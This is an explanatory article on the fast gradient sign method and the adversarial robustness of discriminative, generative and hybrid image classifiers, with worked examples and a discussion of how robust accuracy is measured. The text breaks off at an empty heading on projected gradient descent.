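# The Fast Gradient Sign Method and the adversarial robustness of generative and hybrid image classifiers

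## What are adversarial examples, and what makes a classifier generative or hybrid?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a way of fooling an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" and "dog". It changes every pixel's value by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. This usually fools an ordinary neural network, which might output "dog" when a person still sees a cat. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. A classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that it keeps giving the right label despite such changes.

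Most image classifiers learn only to predict labels. Some also learn what images look like, and researchers have long hoped this would make them harder to fool.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. Many robustness experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs that are each 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a vector x of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. In the usual 8-bit format, each number is a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 so the values run from 0 to 1.

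The network is a function f with adjustable weights, written θ, which turns x into one real number per class. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ exp(f(x)[y′])

Here f(x)[y] is the logit for class y, and the sum runs over all classes y′. Suppose a cat-and-dog network gives a photograph a logit of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7, so the probability of "cat" is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 88%.

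The standard measure of how wrong the network's prediction is during training is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is −log 0.88, about 0.13, if the photograph shows a cat, and −log 0.12, about 2.1, if it shows a dog.

### One loss, two gradients

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. The loss depends on both the weights and the pixels, so it has one gradient with respect to the weights and another with respect to the pixels.

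Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to adjust them repeatedly, a little at a time, in the direction that lowers the loss, while the images stay fixed. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image in the direction that raises the loss. Backpropagation, the algorithm that carries derivatives backwards through a network's layers, computes both gradients, so anyone who can train a network already has the tools to attack it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, relied on this to design an attack that needs little computation.

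The pixel gradient lets an attacker combine many tiny changes into a large increase in the loss. Suppose that changing any one value in the cat photograph by 1/255 raises the loss by only 0.001. Nobody would notice that change, and it would barely affect the prediction. But the image has 3,072 values, and the attacker can change each one in the direction that raises the loss. If the slopes held steady, the loss would rise by about 3, and the probability of "cat" would fall from 88% to about 4%.

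### The discovery

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. Researchers had demonstrated them against the linear classifiers in spam filters by 2004, according to a history of the field by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. In 2013, two groups independently used gradients to search for them. Battista Biggio and colleagues attacked linear classifiers, support vector machines and small neural networks. Christian Szegedy and colleagues attacked the deep networks that had recently become the leading method for image recognition, and coined the term "adversarial example".

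Szegedy's group started from an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the closest image x′ that the network would label l. That problem is hard to solve directly. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains, they minimised a substitute, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1:

c · ‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′, l)

The distance term keeps x′ near the original, and the loss term is small when the network assigns the label l. The constant c sets the weight of the distance term relative to the loss. A large c hardly changes the image but may leave the label unchanged, while a small c changes the label but alters the image more. The group used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that improves its answer over many gradient evaluations. They searched for the value of c that gave the nearest adversarial example, so each adversarial image required a series of optimisation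 runs.

The results were surprising enough to start a field of research. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, some of the adversarial images were indistinguishable from the originals by eye. Goodfellow and his co-authors also stress that the same altered image often fooled other networks, including ones with different architectures or training images. An accident in one network's weights could not explain that. The method was too slow to be practical for generating new adversarial examples throughout training. FGSM removed that obstacle a year later because it needs only one gradient step.

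### How large is a small change?

We need a number to define "slightly." If an attacker changes an image with three pixel values from (100, 150, 200) to (103, 150, 196), the change is (3, 0, −4).

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, here 4.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, here √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5.

On the 0-to-1 scale, the same two measurements are 4/255 and 5/255, or about 0.016 and 0.020. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm and on a stated pixel scale.

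The two norms permit different attacks. An L∞ budget of 4 lets the attacker change all three values by 4 at once, which gives an L2 length of 6.9. An L2 budget of 5 rules out that change but allows a change of 5 to a single value, which the L∞ budget forbids. The L2 length of a change that uses the full L∞ budget on every value grows with the size of the image. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 gives an L2 length of about 0.87. A claim that a classifier withstands "ε = 0.5" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the norm.

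Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L∞ norm by the precision of digital images. An 8-bit file discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react when every value changes by less than that. But on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, which allows plainly visible changes. They defended this by saying that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits. A budget is therefore meant to allow only changes that would not alter a person's answer, and how well it does this depends on the images.

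### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines white-box attacks as those with complete access to the model's architecture and parameters. NIST's definition also includes the training data and any defences.

A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's output, which may be probabilities or just a label. This is often enough to mount an attack. The attacker can estimate the gradient from many queries, though recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000, according to NIST. Alternatively, the attacker can train a substitute network, run a white-box attack on it, and rely on the resulting adversarial examples to transfer to the target model.

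Researchers testing a classifier's robustness concentrate on white-box attacks because these come closest to the worst case, although black-box attacks are closer to what a real intruder could do.

### What a classifier learns from cats and dogs

Suppose a training set holds thousands of photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, each with its label. The product rule of probability splits the probability of a photograph x together with its label y into two factors, p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x). In logarithms the factors become a sum:

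log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The label term, log p(y | x), measures how well the model predicts the label from the photograph. Its negative is the cross-entropy loss. The image term, log p(x), measures how probable the photograph is under the model, whatever animal it shows.

A **discriminative classifier**, such as the standard supervised network, trains on the label term alone. It needs to learn only what separates the two classes, which might be the shape of the muzzle, or grass if most of the dogs stood on lawns. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes how a network comes to rely on such features. Once a convenient feature fits most of the training images, the loss on those images flattens out, and little gradient remains to push the network towards anything else. A textbook, *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025),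 compares the discriminative model to a person who can tell German from Portuguese without speaking either, and who might confidently assign a page of Finnish to one of the two. The cat-and-dog network is in the same position with a photograph of a rabbit, because its two probabilities must add up to one.

A **generative classifier** learns how probable an image is under each class, p(x | cat) and p(x | dog), and then applies Bayes' rule:

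p(cat | x) = p(x | cat) p(cat) / [p(x | cat) p(cat) + p(x | dog) p(dog)]

If cats and dogs are equally common, this means picking the class under which the photograph is more probable. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) points out that the classifier has to evaluate the image once for every class, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of classes. The benefit is that the training objective covers the whole picture, including the fur, legs and lawn.

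An attacker can still change the label. Suppose the model computes log p(x | cat) = −5,000 and log p(x | dog) = −5,004 for a photograph. With equal priors, the class probabilities depend only on the difference between these values, and a difference of 4 gives "cat" a probability of 98%. The attacker only has to close that gap, which is small compared with the values themselves, and can do so without making the photograph improbable as a cat.

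Generative classifiers also have a reputation for being less accurate than discriminative ones. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001), Ng and Jordan cite the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice to solve the classification problem directly, without first solving the more general problem of modelling the inputs. But when they compared naive Bayes, a simple generative classifier, with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, each had an advantage. Logistic regression reached the lower error given enough data, but naive Bayes could reach its own, higher minimum error with far fewer examples.

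Generative training can give a poor classifier when its model of the inputs is wrong. Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, illustrated this with a toy problem, fitting two elongated clouds of points with a model that could represent only round ones. Purely generative training produced a class boundary at right angles to the correct one. A mixture of generative and discriminative training worked best.

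A **hybrid objective** is such a mixture. Its most common form keeps both terms of the identity and puts a weight λ on one of them:

log p(y | x) + λ log p(x)

The weight λ compensates for an image having thousands of dimensions while a label has one. A cat-and-dog classifier that guesses at random has a label term of only 0.69, while the image term can run into the thousands, so training with λ = 1 mostly improves the image term. *Invertible DenseNets with Concatenated LipSwish* (2021) therefore tried setting λ to one divided by the number of dimensions, as well as to 0 and 1.

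"Hybrid" also covers other designs. *Hybrid Discriminative-Generative Training via Contrastive Learning* (2020) pairs the label term with log p(x | y), the probability of the image given its class. Some networks replace the probability with a reconstruction error, a penalty for failing to rebuild the input image. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) obtained both the label term and the probability term from the logits of one ordinary network and named the design the joint energy-based model (JEM).

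Even the term "purely generative" is used in different ways. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a series of JEMs, using a coefficient to shift the objective from only the label term to only the image term. They call the model trained only on the image term purely generative, but that term, log p(x), contains no labels, so the model is not a generative classifier in Ng and Jordan's sense. Results for one of these objectives may not apply to another.

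### Harder to fool than what?

Papers often claim that the image term improves adversarial robustness. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), for example, lists robustness among the benefits that earlier work reported for joint training. The strength of such a claim depends on the comparison used to support it.

Chang Ortega and colleagues criticise comparisons of generative and discriminative models with human vision because the models usually differ in architecture, size and training data as well as in objective. The same criticism applies to comparisons of robustness. If a generative classifier resists an attack that fools a standard supervised network, we can attribute the difference to the image term only if the rest of the set-up was the same.

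Adversarial training is a more demanding comparison. It trains a network on correctly labelled adversarial images, generated anew at each step. NIST lists it among the few defences that have remained effective, though it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Early results for hybrids are modest by comparison. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) reports that JEMs have "surprising inherent robustness" but ranks them below adversarially trained networks. The questions are whether the image-modelling term itself makes a classifier harder to fool than the same network without it, and whether the gain is large enough to matter when compared with adversarial training.

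## How does the fast gradient sign method fool a classifier in one step?

A network's loss is a complicated function of thousands of pixel values, so it is hard to find the change within a given size limit that raises the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues simplified the problem by replacing the loss with a linear approximation around the image. A one-line formula gives the change that raises this approximation most within the same limit.

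### Deriving the step

Write J(θ, x, y) for the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x with correct label y. Write g for the gradient of J with respect to the pixels, also written ∇ₓJ. If the attacker adds a small change η to the image, the loss becomes approximately

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

Under an L∞ budget, the attacker may choose any value between −ε and ε for each ηᵢ. Changing one pixel uses up none of the allowance for the others, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. If the slope gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. The steepness of the slope makes no difference to the choice, so only its sign appears in the formula:

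x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The approximate loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes.

An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. The approximate loss then rises most when each pixel changes in proportion to its slope, which gives x′ = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂. For two pixels with slopes 3 and 4 and a budget of 1, the L∞ attack changes both by 1 and raises the approximate loss by 7, while the L2 attack changes them by 0.6 and 0.8 and raises it by 5. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, credit Miyato and colleagues with the L2 version.

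### Running the attack

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network forward on x and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Run backpropagation to get the gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Take the sign of each entry, multiply by ε and add the result to x.
4. Clip any value that has left the valid range, for example by setting 1.05 back to 1 on the 0-to-1 scale.

The attack therefore takes one forward and one backward pass, about as much computation as training on the image once. Clipping keeps the change within the budget because it only makes changes smaller, but it can weaken the attack. For example, a black pixel stays black if the attack tries to darken it. The *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* by Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) describes clipping as optional in CleverHans, a widely used library of attacks, so two FGSM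 scores at the same ε may come from slightly different attacks.

The attacker can also aim for a particular wrong label t. In this targeted version, the attacker computes the loss for t instead of the correct label and steps downhill:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t))

Akhtar and Mian describe a variant by Kurakin and colleagues that sets t to the class the network rates least likely. A random target can produce an uninteresting error, such as mistaking one breed of dog for another. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compared targeted with untargeted attacks on several image datasets and network designs. Targeted attacks needed only slightly larger changes to the image, and the gap narrowed as image resolution rose.

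### A worked example

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier to attack by hand. It computes a score z = w·x + b and predicts the positive class if z is above zero. The probability of the positive class is 1 / (1 + e^−z). Take three pixels, with

w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = −0.8, x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.4)

The score is 1.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.30, so the classifier gives the positive class a probability of 57%. Suppose the positive class is correct and the attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.1.

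For a positive example the loss is log(1 + e^−z). Its gradient with respect to x is −w multiplied by the probability of the wrong class, 0.43, which gives (−0.85, 0.43, −0.21). The signs are (−1, +1, −1), so the attack produces

x′ = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3)

The new score is 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.15 − 0.8 = −0.05. The probability of the positive class drops to 49% and the label flips, although no pixel has changed by more than 0.1. The score fell by 0.35, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 3.5).

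No other change within this budget lowers the score further. The score is linear in the pixels, and the loss always rises as the score falls, so FGSM finds the worst case for logistic regression. A step along the gradient itself, with the same Euclidean length of 0.17, would lower the score by 0.40, but it would change the first pixel by 0.15, which exceeds the L∞ budget.

### Why so many tiny changes add up

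With three pixels, the attack only just succeeded. With n pixels and weights of average size m, it moves the score by ε·m·n. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so if m = 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the score moves by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. That is enough to reduce a classifier's confidence in the right answer from 99% to about 0.5%.

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random, most of the effects cancel. When all the weights have size m, the typical change in the score is ε·m·√n, here 0.25 × 0.05 × 28 = 0.35. The attack changes the score √n times as much, here 28 times, because it chooses the direction of each pixel's change so that all the effects add up.

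This also suggests that training on noisy images should offer little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by training a network on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. The network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out a weakness in the ε·m·n argument. The attack's effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score itself, as long as the weights and pixel values keep their usual sizes, so the ratio between them stays the same. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about fifty times as many, and trained a linear classifier on each version. To fool it on 99% of the test digits, they needed an L2 change of 4.6 for the small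 images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the classifier was no easier to fool on the larger images.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues got the opposite result with deep networks. They shrank high-resolution images in stages, so the content stayed the same while the number of pixels varied. The higher the resolution, the smaller the change to the image the attack needed to reach a given success rate. The earlier experiment enlarged digits by interpolation, which adds pixels but no detail, whereas a sharper photograph contains fine texture that a deep network can learn to use. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle the cause, which could lie in how high-dimensional geometry interacts with real images or in the design of the networks.

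### The attack on real networks

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on several classifiers, including deep maxout networks and a softmax classifier with no hidden layers. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions.

| Images | Classifier | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
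| MNIST, 3s and 7s only | Logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The logistic regression model misclassified only 1.6% of the unaltered digits. Under attack, the deep networks made slightly fewer errors than the softmax classifier but assigned much higher confidence to their wrong answers.

The budgets in the table are on different scales. On MNIST, ε = 0.25 is a quarter of the full pixel range. Preprocessing gave the CIFAR-10 pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so ε = 0.1 is a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the full pixel range.

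The paper's best-known example is an ImageNet photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, classified it correctly with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it classified the image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. That ε matches the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet rescales the pixels, and the change is invisible to people. In wider tests on ImageNet, cited by Akhtar and Mian, Kurakin and colleagues measured error rates of 63–69% under the attack.

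The paper also found that combining networks gives little protection, so the errors can't be explained by random quirks in each network that would cancel out in a group. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, trained from different random starting points, misclassified 91.1% of images designed to fool the whole ensemble. When the attack used only one member's gradient, the ensemble still misclassified 87.9%. The attack also fooled a generative network.

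### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Engineers choose nearly linear components, such as the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, because they are easier to train. If a network behaves almost like logistic regression near an image, the ε·m·n argument applies to it as well. Before 2014, researchers mostly suspected that networks were vulnerable because they were so nonlinear. Szegedy's group had compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which are extremely rare among the real numbers but lie arbitrarily close to every one of them.

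Besides the success of the attack, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" offered evidence from a plot of the ten logits for one MNIST digit as it moved steadily along the FGSM direction. The curves consisted of long straight segments, and the classifications stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples therefore lay along a broad stretch of the line rather than in isolated pockets.

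"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests whether different models make the same mistakes, by showing a softmax classifier images made to fool a maxout network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near stored prototypes and so is far from linear, the figure was 54.3%. This fits the idea that deep networks resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data.

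Later work confirms that adversarial examples occupy broad regions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) started from each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. They then repeated the search for up to 50 directions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. The boundary stayed close to the image in all these directions, and its distance grew slowly and smoothly from one to the next.

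But broad regions do not require a linear network, and a direct test of linearity gave evidence against the hypothesis. A ReLU network is exactly linear within small regions of the input space, and its slopes change at the borders between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed how to calculate every border that a straight line crosses. They applied this method to the line from a test image to its FGSM version. If the network were linear along that line, the line would cross no borders. They found many crossings, typically more than in a random direction.

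Crossing a border might not matter if the gradient hardly changed, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way. The average difference was more than 250%. They conclude that the central assumption of the linear explanation is false.

FGSM had nevertheless fooled the networks on these images. The attack can work without predicting the loss accurately, because a rough direction is often enough to raise the loss as far as necessary. Its success is therefore much weaker evidence of linearity than it first appeared.

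Networks trained to resist attack are also a problem for the hypothesis. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that they cross up to five times fewer borders than ordinary networks over the same distance, so they are more linear. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the decision boundary and moves it further away. A function can be perfectly linear and still hard to attack if its slopes are small.

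### Where one step goes wrong

A single bend in the network can be enough to defeat the attack. Suppose an attacker changes one pixel by a, and the correct class leads the runner-up by

0.1 − a + 4 · ReLU(a − 0.15)

At a = 0 the lead is 0.1 and falls at a rate of 1. With a budget of 0.3, the straight-line approximation gives a lead of 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, which would make the classifier wrong. But the ReLU switches on at a = 0.15, and the lead starts to rise. The real lead at a = 0.3 is 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.4, so the classifier is right and more confident than before the attack. The full step misses the adversarial example at a = 0.15, well inside the budget, where the lead is −0.05 and the classifier is wrong.

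Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a small network on MNIST that classified 98.63% of unaltered test digits correctly. They compared FGSM with PGD, which takes many small gradient steps within the same perturbation budget ε. At ε = 0.02, accuracy was almost the same under FGSM (97.67%) and PGD (97.58%). At ε = 0.15, it was 60.20% under FGSM but only 32.47% under PGD, so for at least 27% of the test digits, FGSM's single step missed an adversarial example that existed within the budget. By ε = 0.30, both attacks had reduced accuracy to below 2%.

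In Kurakin's ImageNet results, lengthening the step hardly changed the error rate, which stayed between 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. If the loss had kept rising in a straight line, the longest step would have raised it sixteen times as much as the shortest.

### Fragile features

Tanay and Griffin also showed that a linear classifier need not have adversarial examples. They made two classes of 100 × 100 pixel images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and separated the classes perfectly. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half of the image grey, which would make the class unclear to a person too. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and a large number of pixels are not enough to explain adversarial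 examples.

A classifier's vulnerability depends on which features it uses. Suppose feature A is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, while feature B is +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. If a positive score means "cat", a classifier that uses the score A and one that uses A + 40B are both perfectly accurate on unaltered images. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 can lower A from 1 to 0.9 for a cat, and B from 0.05 to −0.05, the value for a dog. The first classifier still labels the cat correctly, but the second classifier's score falls from 3 to 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so it labels the cat a dog.

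Tanay and Griffin describe the second case as a tilted boundary. The images vary very little along B, so the boundary can tilt in that direction and pass close to them without misclassifying any. They attribute the most severe cases to overfitting, and found that stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the problem.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that fragile features are often real patterns in the data that also help the network on new images. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) makes this idea precise for linear classifiers. A feature's usefulness is its average agreement with the correct label, and its robustness is the same average after the worst allowed attack. In the cat-and-dog example, feature A has a usefulness of 1 and a robustness of 0.9, while feature B has a usefulness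 of 0.05 and a robustness of −0.05. In their model, protecting some features lowers accuracy, but protecting others does not.

The main evidence for this account is an experiment by Ilyas's group, summarised in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024). The group trained a network only on adversarial images, each with the wrong label that the attack had produced. For example, if another network mistook an altered picture of a dog for a cat, the picture was labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. Even so, the new network did well on ordinary test images. It could only have learned to recognise real cats if the alterations contained patterns that real cats share.

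This suggests that adversarial changes are not meaningless noise. It does not explain why a network relies so heavily on such patterns, or why many small ones can together outweigh the obvious shape of a dog.

### Features that share directions

A more recent explanation starts inside the network. A hidden layer with 500 units can hold at most 500 features in directions at right angles to each other. If the network needs more, some directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others:

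reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over i ≠ j

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, a vector of length one. In an ordinary image few features are active, so the extra sum is small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing them so that their contributions all have the same sign. These small contributions add up, as they do across the pixels in the ε·m·n argument.

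Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small networks that passed evidence for many classes through a narrower layer. They calculated the best attack from the overlaps between the class directions. PGD's attacks pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. When they widened the layer so that every class had its own direction, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

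The overlaps also help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. When the training data constrained separately trained networks to similar arrangements, 98% of attacks on one network worked on another, compared with only 5% when the data did not constrain the arrangement.

The case is weaker for realistic networks. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and trained it on CIFAR-10. When the layer had two units for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted the attack's side effects on the other classes well, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.16 with ten units. But in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the network's accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly flat as the layer widened. Overlap between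 the class directions therefore cannot fully explain why these networks are vulnerable, though features in earlier layers may overlap too.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In their small networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, and adversarial training reduced both. They also reinterpret the mislabelled-images experiment, suggesting that the attack activates mixtures of useful features, which a new network can learn from.

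Nobody can yet directly count the features in a full-sized network. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. It did this better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, an image classifier. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Bereska and colleagues that used a different measure and found that the number of features can rise as a network becomes more robust.

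## How is accuracy under attack measured?

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change each image up to a stated limit. Since FGSM can miss adversarial examples within that limit, the measured score depends on the attack as well as the classifier.

### The worst case and what an attack finds

Let S(xₙ) be the set of images the attacker may produce from the test image xₙ: those within ε of it in the chosen norm, with every pixel in the valid range. Write ŷ(x′) for the class the network predicts for x′. For N test images,

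robust accuracy = (1/N) Σ min [ŷ(x′) = yₙ], taking each minimum over all x′ in S(xₙ)

The bracket equals 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The image xₙ therefore adds to the score only if the network labels every image in S(xₙ) correctly.

An attack budget allows too many altered versions of an image to check them all. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows about 10^3780 images. An attack tries only a handful of these, so it can fail even when an adversarial example exists. Accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. In the MNIST tests by Hummel and colleagues, for example, accuracy is lower under PGD than under FGSM, so PGD gives the tighter bound.

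Running several attacks can tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy if the tester counts an image as correct only when every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another fools it on images 3 to 6. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 60%, but both fail on only four images, so robust accuracy is at most 40%.

The guide to the RobustBench software on PyPI, an index of Python packages, gives results from a small test in which a network classifies 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. A simple PGD attack reduces accuracy to 58%. A stronger attack makes the network misclassify 19 of the 46, leaving 27 correct, or 54% of all 50 images. A further attack then needs to run only on those 27, and it causes one more error, lowering accuracy to 52%.

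### What a result must state

A robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the following details:

- the norm and the budget ε
- the pixel scale (8/255 is about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale)
- whether the attack clips pixels to the valid range, and whether it does so after every step
- what the attacker knows, such as the weights, the preprocessing and any defence
- the attack's settings, including the number of steps and restarts
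- whether the score counts images that the network misclassified before the attack.

Rounding the budget from 8/255 to 0.031, which RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, marks in its entries, matters little because it changes the budget by only about 0.1/255. Confusing pixel scales can matter much more. Many networks first subtract each colour channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which is about 0.247 for red in CIFAR-10, so a budget of 8/255 becomes 0.127 in the rescaled units. A tester who mistakenly applies 0.031 to the rescaled values allows a change of only about 2/255 on the original scale, and the network will look more robust than it is.

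Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) test attacks on satellite images in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*. They state the attack budget on the 0-to-1 scale, convert it for networks with rescaled inputs, and enforce both the budget and the valid pixel range after every step. They also specify that their white-box attacker knows the model, the preprocessing, the labels and the gradients.

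### Images the network already got wrong

Under the definition above, an image that the network misclassifies without any attack counts as a failure, because S(xₙ) includes the unaltered image. Some researchers instead report the share of initially correct images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), for example, compared 326 image classifiers and divided each one's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy.

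This choice can reverse a comparison. Take two invented networks and 1,000 test images:

| Network | Correct before attack | Correct under attack | Share of all images | Share of initially correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 570 | 57% | 60% |
| B | 800 | 520 | 52% | 65% |

Network A gives more correct answers under attack, while network B loses a smaller fraction of the answers it originally got right. Measuring only that fraction can give a useless classifier a perfect score. A program that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is right on 10% of the test set, and no attack can change its answer, so it scores 100% on initially correct images. Generative classifiers often have lower clean accuracy than discriminative ones, so a comparison between them should report clean and robust accuracy separately.

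### How many images are enough?

Accuracy measured on a sample of N test images has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy. At 50% accuracy on 1,000 images, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points and the 95% margin is about ±3 points. At the same accuracy, the margin is about ±1 point for the 10,000 images in the full CIFAR-10 test set and ±14 points for 50 images. Two networks that score 50% and 53% on separate samples of 1,000 images may therefore be equally robust.

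Results also vary between training runs of the same network. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu et al., 2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.76 points across five independently trained copies of its model.

Testing on more images reduces sampling error, which can make the measured accuracy too high or too low. It does not correct the error from using a weak attack, which can only overstate the classifier's accuracy under attack.

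### Accuracy at every budget

Measuring accuracy at a single attack budget ε gives one point on a curve of accuracy against budget. For each image, let d be the size of the smallest change that makes the network wrong, with d = 0 if it is already wrong. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images with d greater than ε. Suppose five images have distances of 0, 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 and 10/255. Robust accuracy is 80% with no attack, 60% at 2/255, 40% at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255. The median distance, 3/255, summarises the curve in one number.

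An attack also gives only an upper bound on these distances. If it finds an adversarial example at distance 5/255, then d is at most 5/255, but a closer one may exist.

A curve of accuracy across attack budgets can reveal differences between classifiers that don't appear at a single budget. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) plotted such curves for three CIFAR-10 classifiers. One classifier used features from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. This classifier withstood small changes better than a standard supervised network, but it needed adversarial training to compete with robust networks.

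The size of an effect can also depend heavily on the budget. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, studied defences that stop attackers from reconstructing the faces in a network's training data. Lowering the reconstruction rate by one percentage point was associated with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the size of the adversarial change.

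### Projected gradient descent, step by step

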